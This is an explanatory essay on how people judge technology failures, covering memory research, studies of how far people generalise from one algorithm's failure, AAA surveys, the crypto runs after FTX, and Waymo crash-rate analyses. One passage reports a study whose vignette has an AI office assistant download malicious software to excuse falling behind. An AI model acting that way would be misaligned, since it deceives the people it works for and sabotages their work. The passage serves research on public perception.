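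The evidence that felt ease drives judgement is much weaker than its fame suggests. Replication Index suggests that ease could still count for more when people have little settled information, as when they judge how expensive a shop is, than when they judge something they know well, such as their own assertiveness. Weingarten and Hutchinson likewise found smaller effects among people with firm attitudes or expertise. Most people have little settled information about robotaxis, although none of these studies covered them. Even if felt ease did not matter at all, the famous-names result would still stand, because people could have produced it by counting.

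### Stories that readers should discount

A person can recall KitKat's death at once and still decide that it is weak evidence about the average trip. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) tested whether people discount a case in this way. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they gave people a story about the hardships of a woman on welfare, told some that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a control group nothing. The story changed opinions about welfare recipients in general, even among readers told she was atypical.

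A reader who knows little about welfare learns something from one case, so some change of opinion is reasonable, but an atypical case should change it less than a typical one. Hamill's result also seems to conflict with Pachur's conclusion that people discount examples they know only from the news. However, Pachur studied familiar causes of death, while many of Hamill's readers may have had no other welfare recipient in mind. If so, a first story about an unfamiliar technology is harder to discount than another story about a familiar danger.

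Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) also found that false stories left people's beliefs further from the rational answer than false numbers did, yet people held those beliefs with more confidence. Musolff and colleagues attribute this partly to mental simulation, in which readers imagine the events as they read, and they found signs of it in what people reported and in recordings of their speech. The effect also appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them.

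### What is left after a day

People usually judge a technology some time after they read about it. They might read an article on Monday and decide on Friday whether to take a robotaxi. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) studied how this kind of delay affects beliefs. They define a story as qualitative content about a single instance, and a statistic as quantitative data about a collection of instances. For one product, participants might read how many of a sample of reviews were positive, and for another, a detailed account of one customer's experience. They then estimated how favourable the product's reviews were overall, either straight away or a day later.

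At first the statistics moved beliefs more than the stories did, which is sensible, since a statistic summarises many reviews. Over a day, the effect of the statistics faded by 73%, while the effect of the stories faded by only 32%.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a reassuring statistic lowers your estimate of a danger by 20 points and an alarming story raises it by 15. Together they leave you 5 points less worried. If both effects fade at the average rates, the next day the statistic lowers your estimate by only 5.4 points while the story still raises it by 10.2, so you are about 5 points more worried than you were at the start. At those rates, the story has the larger effect after a day if its initial effect was more than about 40% of the statistic's. Beliefs may not add up so neatly, but the example shows how someone could respond sensibly to both at first and a day later be influenced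 mostly by the story.

Recall seems to explain the gap. According to *Stories, statistics, and memory* (2024), a summary of a later draft, people retrieved stories more accurately than statistics, and failure to retrieve was the main reason for the gap. The experiments also showed that the stories' qualitative detail caused the difference. An abstract of the 2022 version adds that reminding people of a statistic's context helped them recall it, so at least some of the forgotten statistics were still in memory but people needed a cue to retrieve them.

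The experiments used product reviews, which are mild compared with a death, and covered only one day. They don't show whether the gap keeps widening over weeks, or whether people would forget a number as quickly if they saw it repeatedly.

### How memories compete

Numbers are harder to recall than stories, which Graeber and his co-authors attribute to interference, in which similar memories make each other harder to retrieve. One percentage looks much like another, while few memories resemble a cat called the Mayor of 16th Street. In *Memory and Probability*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023) built a general model of probability judgement on interference and similarity.

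In the model, a person who has to judge how likely an accident is compares it with the alternative, an uneventful trip. They take each possibility in turn, use it as a cue, and draw memories. A memory is more likely to come up the more it resembles the cue, whether or not it is an example of the right thing. The chance that a draw succeeds is

chance of success = similarity of the relevant memories to the cue / similarity of all memories to the cue,

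where each side adds up the similarity of every memory concerned. The person counts the successful draws for each possibility, and the estimated probability of an accident is the accident's share of all the successes.

Suppose someone remembers one robotaxi accident and 99 uneventful robotaxi trips. A memory that fits the cue has a similarity of 1, and a robotaxi memory that doesn't fit has a similarity of 0.1. When the cue is "accident", the accident contributes 1 and the 99 trips together contribute 9.9, so a draw succeeds 1 time in 10.9, or about 9% of the time. When the cue is "uneventful trip", a draw succeeds 99.9% of the time. Across both cues, the accident accounts for about 8% of the successes, although it is only 1% of this person's robotaxi memories.

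If the person also remembers 500 uneventful rides in ordinary taxis, the estimate rises to 24%. These rides are very similar to uneventful robotaxi rides (0.8) and barely similar to a robotaxi accident (0.01), so they make the uneventful robotaxi rides harder to recall. If the person remembers 20 accidents involving ordinary cars as well, the estimate falls again. Those accidents are very similar to the robotaxi accident (0.8) and barely similar to uneventful robotaxi rides (0.01), so they make the robotaxi accident harder to recall.

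| Memories | Success when asked about an accident | Success when asked about an uneventful trip | Estimated chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robotaxi accident, 99 uneventful robotaxi trips | 9.2% | 99.9% | 8% |
| The same, plus 500 uneventful taxi rides | 6.3% | 19.8% | 24% |
| The same, plus 20 ordinary car accidents | 3.1% | 19.8% | 14% |

All the similarities are made up, and the estimates are what a person would reach after many draws. The record of robotaxis is identical in all three rows, so the estimate changes because of memories of other things.

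The wording of the question matters in the same way. If someone is asked to think only of "a robotaxi trip", with no mention of an accident, all 100 robotaxi memories in the first row fit equally well. Ten draws from them will miss the accident 90% of the time, and the person may not think of the danger. Bordalo and colleagues use this to explain why people overestimate unlikely events when someone mentions them and neglect them otherwise. Tversky and Kahneman's flood-plain managers, who had trouble imagining a flood worse than any they had seen, may be an example of this neglect.

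An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Memory and representativeness*, found direct evidence of interference. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues showed people two groups of images with different mixtures of colours. When they reduced the number of images of a given colour in one group, people remembered that colour as more frequent in the other group. Competition between memories can explain this, but the contents of the other group can't, because they hadn't changed.

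The model is easy to fit to a result after the fact, because different similarities produce different estimates. The image experiment is a stricter test because the researchers controlled the frequencies and predicted the direction of the error. The simple version above also fails for people who have never been in a robotaxi. If they remember three accidents and no rides, that version estimates the chance of an accident at 100%, which hardly anybody believes. They must be using other information, perhaps their experience of other cars or the fact that the company is still in business.

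### When numbers win

Telling people the same thing in a more colourful way usually does not persuade them more. Psychologists had expected that it would, but Taylor and Thompson (1982) reviewed the experiments and found little support for the idea. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, also described the usual result as no effect, though vividness made attitudes more favourable in some experiments and less favourable in others. They argued that the effect depends on whether the thoughts that come to mind are favourable. A gruesome photograph in a safety leaflet might make one reader think about the danger and another about how manipulative the leaflet is.

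This is consistent with the memory experiments. Taylor and Thompson asked about vividness itself, with the content held constant. A story and a statistic also differ in content, and in Graeber's experiments the statistic initially had the larger effect. A study that measures persuasion right after reading could find that statistics persuade more than stories, or equally well, and miss how that changes by the next day.

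*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and provides the clearest evidence on when anecdotes persuade more than statistics, and when they don't. Anecdotes persuaded more when people were emotionally engaged, because the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or it affected them personally. Statistics persuaded more when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health, or it affected other people. So a story should sway someone most when they are deciding whether to put their own child in a robotaxi. The same person would probably rely on the statistics when reading about faulty parcel-sorting machines in another country.

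That pattern suggests that the emotional reaction itself matters, but it can't show whether emotion changes what people recall or how they use what they recall. The comparison is also between separate studies, and those about severe threats differ from those about mild ones in more ways than the severity of the threat. In a narrower field, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that narratives raised people's perception of environmental risks, more so on video, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on circumstances.

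A persuasive story may also have made people's beliefs more accurate if it frightened them about a real danger they had been ignoring.

### What you can check in your own judgement

To judge whether a story has influenced you, it is better to look at what you can recall than to ask yourself whether it did. Your own answer is weak evidence, because Musolff and colleagues found the effect in people who said they were unaffected.

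You can check your impression of a technology by trying to recall one ordinary, successful use of it, with a place and a rough date. Many people who can describe KitKat's death in detail will recall nothing, or only a general idea that the cars drive around all day. If that happens to you, the cases behind your impression are all failures. But being unable to recall a successful use isn't evidence of anything by itself. Someone who takes a robotaxi to work every morning may also struggle to pick out a single ride, because the rides are so alike.

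If you list the failures you know of, with places and dates, what felt like a long series of accidents may turn out to be two, one of which you heard about on five occasions. The exercise can also mislead you. If you struggle to recall a fourth accident, you may start to feel that accidents are rare, even though you have only learned how many you remember.

It also helps to write down the chance that a trip ends in an accident and later, without looking at the first answer, the chance that it ends without one. The two should add up to 100%, so answers of 1% and 99.99% can't both be right. The second answer implies a 0.01% chance of an accident, so the change in wording alone changed the estimate by a factor of a hundred.

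Finally, if you have read a failure rate, you can test your memory by waiting a day and then trying to write down the number and what it counted, such as injuries per million miles. If you remember the cat but not the number, it's worth rereading the page the number came from before you decide anything.

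## Decide which products the failure speaks about

Before you look up how often a technology fails, you have to decide which products it includes. KitKat's death could be evidence about Waymo's cars, all robotaxis, or anything that drives itself, and each group has its own trips and accidents. Generalisation means treating a failure of one product as evidence about other products of its kind. Margarita Lara generalised when she said she would not vote to allow robotaxis in her neighbourhood, whichever company ran them.

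Whether it is a mistake to judge other products by one product's failure depends on what the products have in common, which most people who hear about an accident don't know. They have to guess, and experiments suggest they tend to think machines are more alike than people are.

### Failures by algorithms and failures by people

For *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 studies with 3,724 people, and published their plans for each before collecting the data. In one study, people read a news article, adapted from a real one, about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Half the readers learned that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make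 wrong calculations, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Two more studies with adapted news articles found almost the same difference, 0.35 in a representative American sample and 0.34 among people who worked or had trained in technology. These effects are modest. If you picked one reader at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Most of the later studies found larger differences, up to 0.99 in one about a police department's attempts to prevent child abuse.

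Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing algorithms as more alike than employees. In a study of unemployment benefits, 502 people also rated how similar the algorithms or employees doing this work were to one another. The average rating was 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for employees. Statistically, these ratings accounted for about 70% of the difference in expected failures. This is only a correlation, though, and some people may have rated the algorithms as similar because they already expected the second one to fail. People who scored well on a 16-question test about AI generalised just as much as those who scored badly.

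Another study, of 403 people, tested the explanation more directly. Some read that each state relies on different contractors, so the algorithms have very little in common. People who didn't read this rated another algorithm at 5.28 and another person at 4.39. Those who did gave ratings of 4.64 and 4.45, too close to count as a difference. People apparently generalised less from one algorithm to another when they had a reason to think the algorithms differed.

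The effect also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Readers rated that arrangement at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone and 4.60 for a person. This result is harder to interpret. Readers could still have believed that all the algorithms were alike, but given the lower rating because a person checking the calculations might catch the errors.

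The paper's subtitle says that people "overgeneralize" AI failures, but the experiments show only that people generalise more from algorithms than from employees, not how much generalisation would have been right. Longoni and colleagues think the real systems are unlikely to be similar, since agencies either build their own or hire various contractors. Yet a contractor can sell one system to several states, while an employee's bad judgement isn't copied to other states' offices. In several studies, readers also learned that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate, so it was reasonable to expect errors from both employees and algorithms.

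The studies also did not include a group that read about no failure, so some of the difference could have existed before participants read the article. But general distrust of algorithms does not explain all of the difference, because that distrust should have persisted even when participants were told that the algorithms came from different contractors.

In one of the smaller studies, readers were told that the same error was made by an algorithm, a person or a brand, and were then asked about another of the same kind. They rated another algorithm at 5.14, another person at 4.46 and another brand at 4.21. Nobody in these studies read about cars, but if the result carries over to robotaxis, a headline that blames "a driverless car" would damage other companies more than one that blames Waymo, even when both describe the same accident.

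### One bad assistant

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) did include people who read about no misconduct. In the misconduct story, an office assistant downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupts everyone else's work. In the control version, the assistant downloads ordinary software. The assistant was a chatbot for some readers and a human for others. Readers then rated how likely the assistant's whole group was to behave badly, again from 1 to 7.

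| Group that readers rated | After ordinary behaviour | After misconduct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Study 1: human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| Study 2: AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Study 2: humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first study, with about 720 people, misconduct damaged the reputation of both groups by amounts that did not differ significantly. Manoli and colleagues note that this is in tension with Longoni's results. The conflict is milder than it sounds, because the damage was larger for chatbots and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). In the second study, with 684 people, one AI's misconduct made AIs in general look worse, while one human's misconduct barely changed the reputation of humans in general.

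Between the two studies, the researchers gave the assistant a name, widened the group from assistants to all AIs or all humans, and had everyone rate both groups. Any of these changes could have produced the new result. The wider group is a plausible cause because readers had met thousands of humans before they heard of the one in the study.

Someone who knows many members of a group has good reason to change their mind about the group less after meeting one more. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people have too little experience with AIs to have settled expectations of them. If so, part of the double standard is a sensible response to knowing little.

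Both papers build on earlier research about whether people keep using an algorithm after it makes a mistake. As Longoni and colleagues summarise it, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people had no preference between an algorithm and a human adviser when they didn't know how well either performed. After seeing the adviser make a mistake, they abandoned the algorithm more readily than the human, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

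Later studies found limits to this effect. Berger and colleagues found in 2021 that the extra loss of trust disappeared if the algorithm could learn, and Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people relied more on algorithms than on humans for numerical estimates. Algorithm aversion is also directed at the particular algorithm that failed. If a navigation app sends you into a lake, you can delete it and still trust other navigation apps as much as before.

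### What drivers told AAA

In March 2018 one of Uber's driverless cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the driver of a Tesla Model X died in a crash in California. Two months later, Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported an American Automobile Association (AAA) survey in which 73% of US drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63% in late 2017. Among millennials the figure rose from 49% to 64%.

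This looks like generalising from two companies to a whole category. AAA's Greg Brannon said the results showed that "any incident" was likely to shake trust. The longer series makes that harder to believe. Fortune (2017) gave the figure for early 2017, and *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* gave the figure from the annual survey after the crashes. The later figures come from Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

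| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear was higher in early 2017 than after the 2018 crashes. It fell by 15 points within a year of that early 2017 reading, and Fortune (2018) reported that 20 million more drivers than a year earlier would trust a self-driving vehicle. If fear can fall that far for reasons other than the crashes, it can also rise by 10 points for other reasons. Whether fear had risen by 2019 also depends on the starting point, since the 2019 figure is higher than the late 2017 figure but slightly lower than the spring 2018 one.

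To show that the crashes caused the rise, you would need to know what drivers would have said in spring 2018 if the crashes hadn't happened. You can't learn this from a survey series, because the news reached the whole country and left no comparable group of drivers who missed it. Researchers could get closer by comparing people who happened to see the coverage with similar people who didn't, or by asking the same people before and after the coverage.

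Some of the movement is also due to chance. According to Kelley Blue Book, the 2025 survey questioned 888 adults and had a margin of error of 4.4 points. If the 2024 survey had the same margin, the margin for the difference is about 6.2 points, so the five-point fall from 66% to 61% might not be real. The rises in 2018 and 2023 are too large to dismiss as chance, if those samples were of similar size.

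Respondents may have been thinking of driver-support systems as well as driverless cars. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision. Someone who believes that will count a crash involving such a system as a failure of driverless cars, even though these systems, unlike driverless cars, require a driver to watch the road.

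Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that in a 2026 survey, 71% of 5,119 adults said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in one. This figure doesn't extend AAA's series on fear, since a person can be uncomfortable without being afraid. Among people who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. The rides may have reassured them, but people who were already comfortable are also more likely to take one.

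People judge different kinds of automation separately. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers grew more comfortable over those years with fully automated subways and trains, but less comfortable with robotaxis and private driverless cars.

### Withdrawals after FTX

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers of other companies had to decide whether to leave their money where it was. Records of their withdrawals show how they acted, whereas surveys record what people say about a category.

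The Chicago Fed's *A Retrospective on the Crypto Runs of 2022* (2023) used bankruptcy filings to estimate these withdrawals. FTX's customers withdrew 37% of their funds, almost all in two days. That month, customers also withdrew about 21% of their investments from Genesis and 12% from BlockFi, two companies that paid interest on crypto deposits. Both soon stopped withdrawals and later filed for bankruptcy.

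The customers who got out had generalised correctly. BlockFi had taken an investment from FTX, and both BlockFi and Genesis had lent heavily to Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund that had failed earlier in the year. They also shared a business model, promising customers their money on demand while putting it into risky investments that were hard to sell. But we can't tell from these figures how often such a generalisation is correct, because only companies that went bankrupt had to file them.

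In *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers*, Saggese, Sigmund and colleagues (2026) tracked money in and out of 12 Austrian crypto companies, using the blockchain addresses that Austria requires such companies to report. After FTX failed, withdrawals that looked like those of ordinary customers rose and stayed high, although the Austrian companies were solvent. Transfers that looked institutional included deposits as well as withdrawals. The researchers read the withdrawals as a loss of confidence in the whole sector, since nothing had come out about these companies.

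Customers still distinguished between types of exchange after FTX went bankrupt. A later revision of *On The Quality Of Cryptocurrency Markets* (2021) compared trading on Binance and Kraken, which hold customers' assets as FTX did, with trading on Uniswap, a decentralised exchange whose users keep their own. In the two months after the bankruptcy, trading fell on Binance and Kraken but held steady on Uniswap. That distinction is roughly right if the danger lies in handing your assets to a company, though the exchanges differ in other ways too.

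A widely reported total is less useful. Business Insider quoted an estimate by the analytics firm CryptoQuant that users had removed more than $8 billion from exchanges in one week. The Chicago Fed estimates that customers withdrew $7.8 billion from FTX alone over six days. If CryptoQuant's total includes FTX, it may contain little evidence that withdrawals spread to other exchanges.

Withdrawals are also an imperfect measure of what people believe. If you expect other customers to panic, it makes sense to take your money out of even a sound company, because the last to leave may get nothing. Robotaxis are different, because your neighbours' fear of them doesn't make your own ride more dangerous.

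### When generalising is right

A failure is evidence about another product to the extent that the other product shares whatever caused it. It helps to look for concrete similarities, because two products can share a brand or a label such as "driverless car" or "AI" without sharing the cause.

| What the products share | Where the same failure could happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Every product running that version | Software that misreads a construction zone |
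| Parts or suppliers | Products of any make that contain the part | A sensor that fails in heavy rain |
| Operator | Everything the company runs | A company that skips maintenance |
| Incentives | Companies under the same pressure | A lender that must take risks to pay the interest it promised |

Shared code deserves particular attention because identical software can fail everywhere at once. Suppose 1,000 cars pass the same confusing road layout in a day. If each has a human driver with an independent 1% chance of misreading it, you can expect about ten errors. If all the cars instead run the same software, which has a 1% chance of misreading the layout, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance that all 1,000 cars get it wrong.

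If you see one car make the mistake, the chance that the next car makes it is still 1% with human drivers, but close to 100% with identical software. In the second case, it is correct to perceive the machines as all the same rather than treat the first error as one car's bad luck.

Most cases lie somewhere between these two. Let *s* be the chance that another product shares the cause, and *p* the chance that it fails in the same situation if it doesn't. Then

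chance that the other product fails in that situation = *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*,

assuming that a product with the same cause always fails there. If *p* is 1% and you think there is a one in five chance that a competitor's cars share the fault, the answer is about 21%. If you learn that the competitor uses different software and different sensors, *s* might drop to 1%, and the answer to about 2%. These are chances of failing in that situation, which may be very rare, so they are not chances per trip.

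Which cars the death is evidence about depends on its cause. Mike Zeidan, KitKat's owner, thought the car needed more sensors underneath. If he was right, the death is evidence about any car with the same blind spot, including ordinary cars, since human drivers can't see under them either. If the sensors detected the cat and the software pulled away anyway, the death is evidence about Waymo's code and much weaker evidence about other companies.

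Maintenance and software updates can also limit how long a failure stays relevant. A company can fix a fault across its whole fleet as quickly as it introduced it. The old accident is then weaker evidence about the cars now on the road, though it may still be good evidence about how carefully the company tests its software. Waymo paused freeway rides in every market after its cars had entered construction zones, as you would expect if its cars in other states could make the same mistake.

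Companies have an interest in which products you connect to the failure. The one that had the accident may call it an isolated event, and its competitors may say that their products are completely different. To test either claim, you can name the suspected cause and ask whether the other products share it. You can check a specific answer like "We use another supplier for that sensor," but not a general assurance like "Safety is our priority."

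Often nobody knows the cause for months. Until then, you can work with both a narrow group of products that certainly share the code and the operator, and a wide group of products that might share the cause. For KitKat's death, the narrow group is Waymo's cars and the wide group is all robotaxis. To calculate a failure rate, you need to count failures and trips from the same group, because dividing every company's accidents by Waymo's trips alone would give the correct rate for neither Waymo nor robotaxis as a whole.

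## Find the number of uses and work out the failure rate

Waymo's cars had 219 crashes in Los Angeles in 2025 and another 186 by early October 2026, according to KFI AM 640's *Robotaxi Accidents Rise In L.A., Data Show Safer Driving* (2026). *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that crashes there had tripled as the fleet grew, but that crashes per mile had fallen. Someone who hears only that crashes tripled will probably conclude that the cars are getting worse.

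You can rarely look up the numbers of failures and uses needed for a failure rate, because someone first has to decide what counts as each.

### What counts as a failure

More than 80% of the Los Angeles crashes injured nobody, and many crashes in the official records are so slight that a human driver would not report them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes the rules behind those records. Since 2014 California has required companies that test driverless cars to report any crash that causes death, injury or property damage, however small. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, issued an order in 2021 that at first covered any physical contact. One resulting report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

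Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about crashes that injure somebody or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report those either. More than half of all crashes in the United States, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. So you can't compare the 888 collision reports that California's DMV had received with police figures for human drivers, even if you know the mileage.

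In June 2025 NHTSA raised its crash-reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers, so a company whose cars crash as often as before will file fewer reports per mile. If the Los Angeles counts come from these federal reports, the new rule could account for some of the fall in the rate there.

You also have to decide whether a crash counts when somebody else caused it. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) is based on Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from another direction or ran into a moving one. Fault seemed mixed or unclear in only four, including the crash that injured a child in Santa Monica. The reporter also blamed Waymo for a crash in which its car stopped in a freeway lane and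 an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in that time. The rate was 0.78 per million miles for all 78 crashes and 0.05 for those five. Neither figure includes KitKat's death, because both cover only injuries to people.

The lower rate may better show how well the cars drive, although it relies on Waymo's own descriptions. But if you leave out crashes that other people caused, you have to do the same for human drivers, since careful drivers get hit from behind too. Teoh and colleagues and Waymo both avoid this problem by counting every crash, which also suits passengers, who can be hurt whoever is at fault.

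### Which unit of exposure to use

Distance is usually the best unit for crashes, but the comparison still goes wrong if the two sides count different things. On its safety page, Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then hits somebody has one crash in 100 miles. It looks twice as dangerous as the human drivers if their rate counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles, although all three cars crashed once in 100 miles.

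The mistake is easy to make because official summaries often give the number of crashes rather than the number of crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a driverless fleet's record with the first number would make the fleet look almost 1.8 times as bad as it was.

Crashes per mile are also easier to compare than miles per crash. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only a quarter, even though both add 250,000 miles.

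### Which comparison group to use

Crash rates vary a lot between and within cities, so a national average is a poor standard for a fleet that works in a few city centres. The comparison group should have driven in the same places, on the same kinds of road and in the same years.

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in an area, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing average driving with robotaxis, but a sober driver is probably safer than average. Waymo says it knows of no public data on how far sober drivers or human taxi drivers travel, so nobody can work out a local rate for them in the same way.

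In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo describes on the same page, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. Vehicle age therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

### Who holds the data

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund and where Teoh and colleagues work, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that American companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage.

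For the other companies, you often know about a few failures but not the number of miles driven. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough for a person to report, but could not turn them into a rate. Tesla redacts the descriptions in its crash reports, so outsiders can't tell what happened. Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles in China, but Understanding AI points out that the government there publishes no crash data. A short list of known crashes is not evidence of safety if outsiders can't see the full list or the mileage.

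### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose you do have both numbers, and the number of failures is zero. That doesn't make the failure rate zero. If each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make this chance 5%. For large *n* the expression is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so

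95% upper bound with no failures = about 3/*n*.

At this level of confidence, a company with 10,000 failure-free rides can rule out a failure rate above about 3 in 10,000. After a million failure-free rides, it can rule out a rate above 3 in a million.

With one failure in a million uses, the best single estimate of the failure rate is one per million, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6 per million. A million uses would produce at least one failure only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower end, and one or none only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper end. The true rate could plausibly be one in 40 million or one in 180,000, so a person who calls the technology very safe could be right, and so could one who calls it fairly risky.

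| Failures in a million uses | Exact 95% interval, per million |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The interval narrows relative to the estimated failure rate as failures accumulate. Three failures in a billion uses leave as much relative uncertainty as three in a thousand, though the estimated rate is a million times lower.

These intervals account only for chance, not for a bad definition of failure or a wrong mileage figure. They also assume failures are independent, which may not be true of cars that share software.

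### From 1,692 records to one rate

Teoh and colleagues had to make all these choices to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. They started with federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Federal records | 1,692 |
| After removing duplicates and updates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation on | 736 |
| Crashes a person would certainly or possibly have reported to police | 159 |
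| Those involving a Waymo | 89 |
| Those involving a Waymo with nobody at the wheel | 64 |

There were so many duplicates partly because two organisations could file a report on the same crash. General Motors, for example, filed its own report for each one Cruise filed. The researchers then left out incidents in places such as hotel driveways, incidents in which a person was driving, and incidents that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

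The fourth step needed the most judgement. The researchers read the company's description of each of the 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person in an ordinary car would have called the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which ordinary cars don't have. A crash counted if an airbag went off, but probably not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They put 22% of the crashes in the "yes" or "maybe" group.

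Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in this period, so their 64 crashes work out to 1.28 per million miles. In the same places, on roads other than freeways, 900,509 human-driven vehicles were in police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
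|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

IIHS's press release gives 4% for Austin, presumably because of rounding. Both figures are based on two crashes in a little over half a million miles. The exact confidence interval for Waymo's crash rate there is about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so the cars could have been much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. With one crash fewer, the table would have shown a rate 48% lower than that of human drivers.

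The overall figure could also have been misleading, because Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix and the human drivers did not. Multiplying the human crash rate in each city by the miles Waymo drove there gives about 192 crashes in total. Waymo had 64, which is 67% lower, so the mix of cities made almost no difference to the overall figure.

### How far the IIHS result depends on judgement

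How the researchers classified the crashes affects the rate much more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, and the researchers judged that a person would not have reported 308 of them. Counting all 372 gives a rate of 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% higher than the rate for human drivers, while counting only the 25 that the researchers were confident about gives 0.5 per million, which is 88% lower.

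Counting all 372 crashes would be wrong, because nobody counts human drivers' scrapes that way. The result holds unless the researchers misjudged too many cases. Waymo would do no better than human drivers only if a person would have reported about 139 (45%) of the 308 crashes the researchers rejected.

The researchers checked their coding against mentions of police involvement in the federal records, which appeared for 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" ones and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues took this as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high. But they rejected so many crashes that applying these shares to all 736 gives about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 they kept. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, counting by police involvement would put their rate at about 1.7 per million, still 59% lower than the human rate. Police may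 also turn up to a robotaxi crash that they would ignore if it involved two ordinary cars.

Waymo supplied the mileage, and no outside body is required to check it. But an error would have to be very large to reverse the result, because 64 crashes would match the human rate only if the cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

The rate also excludes freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study and the researchers left them out for human drivers too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. This suggests Waymo's cars spent more of their time on slow streets, but nobody outside Waymo has mileage by speed limit to confirm it. The researchers also could not adjust for time of day, which may have worked against Waymo, since 41% of its crashes happened in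 the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

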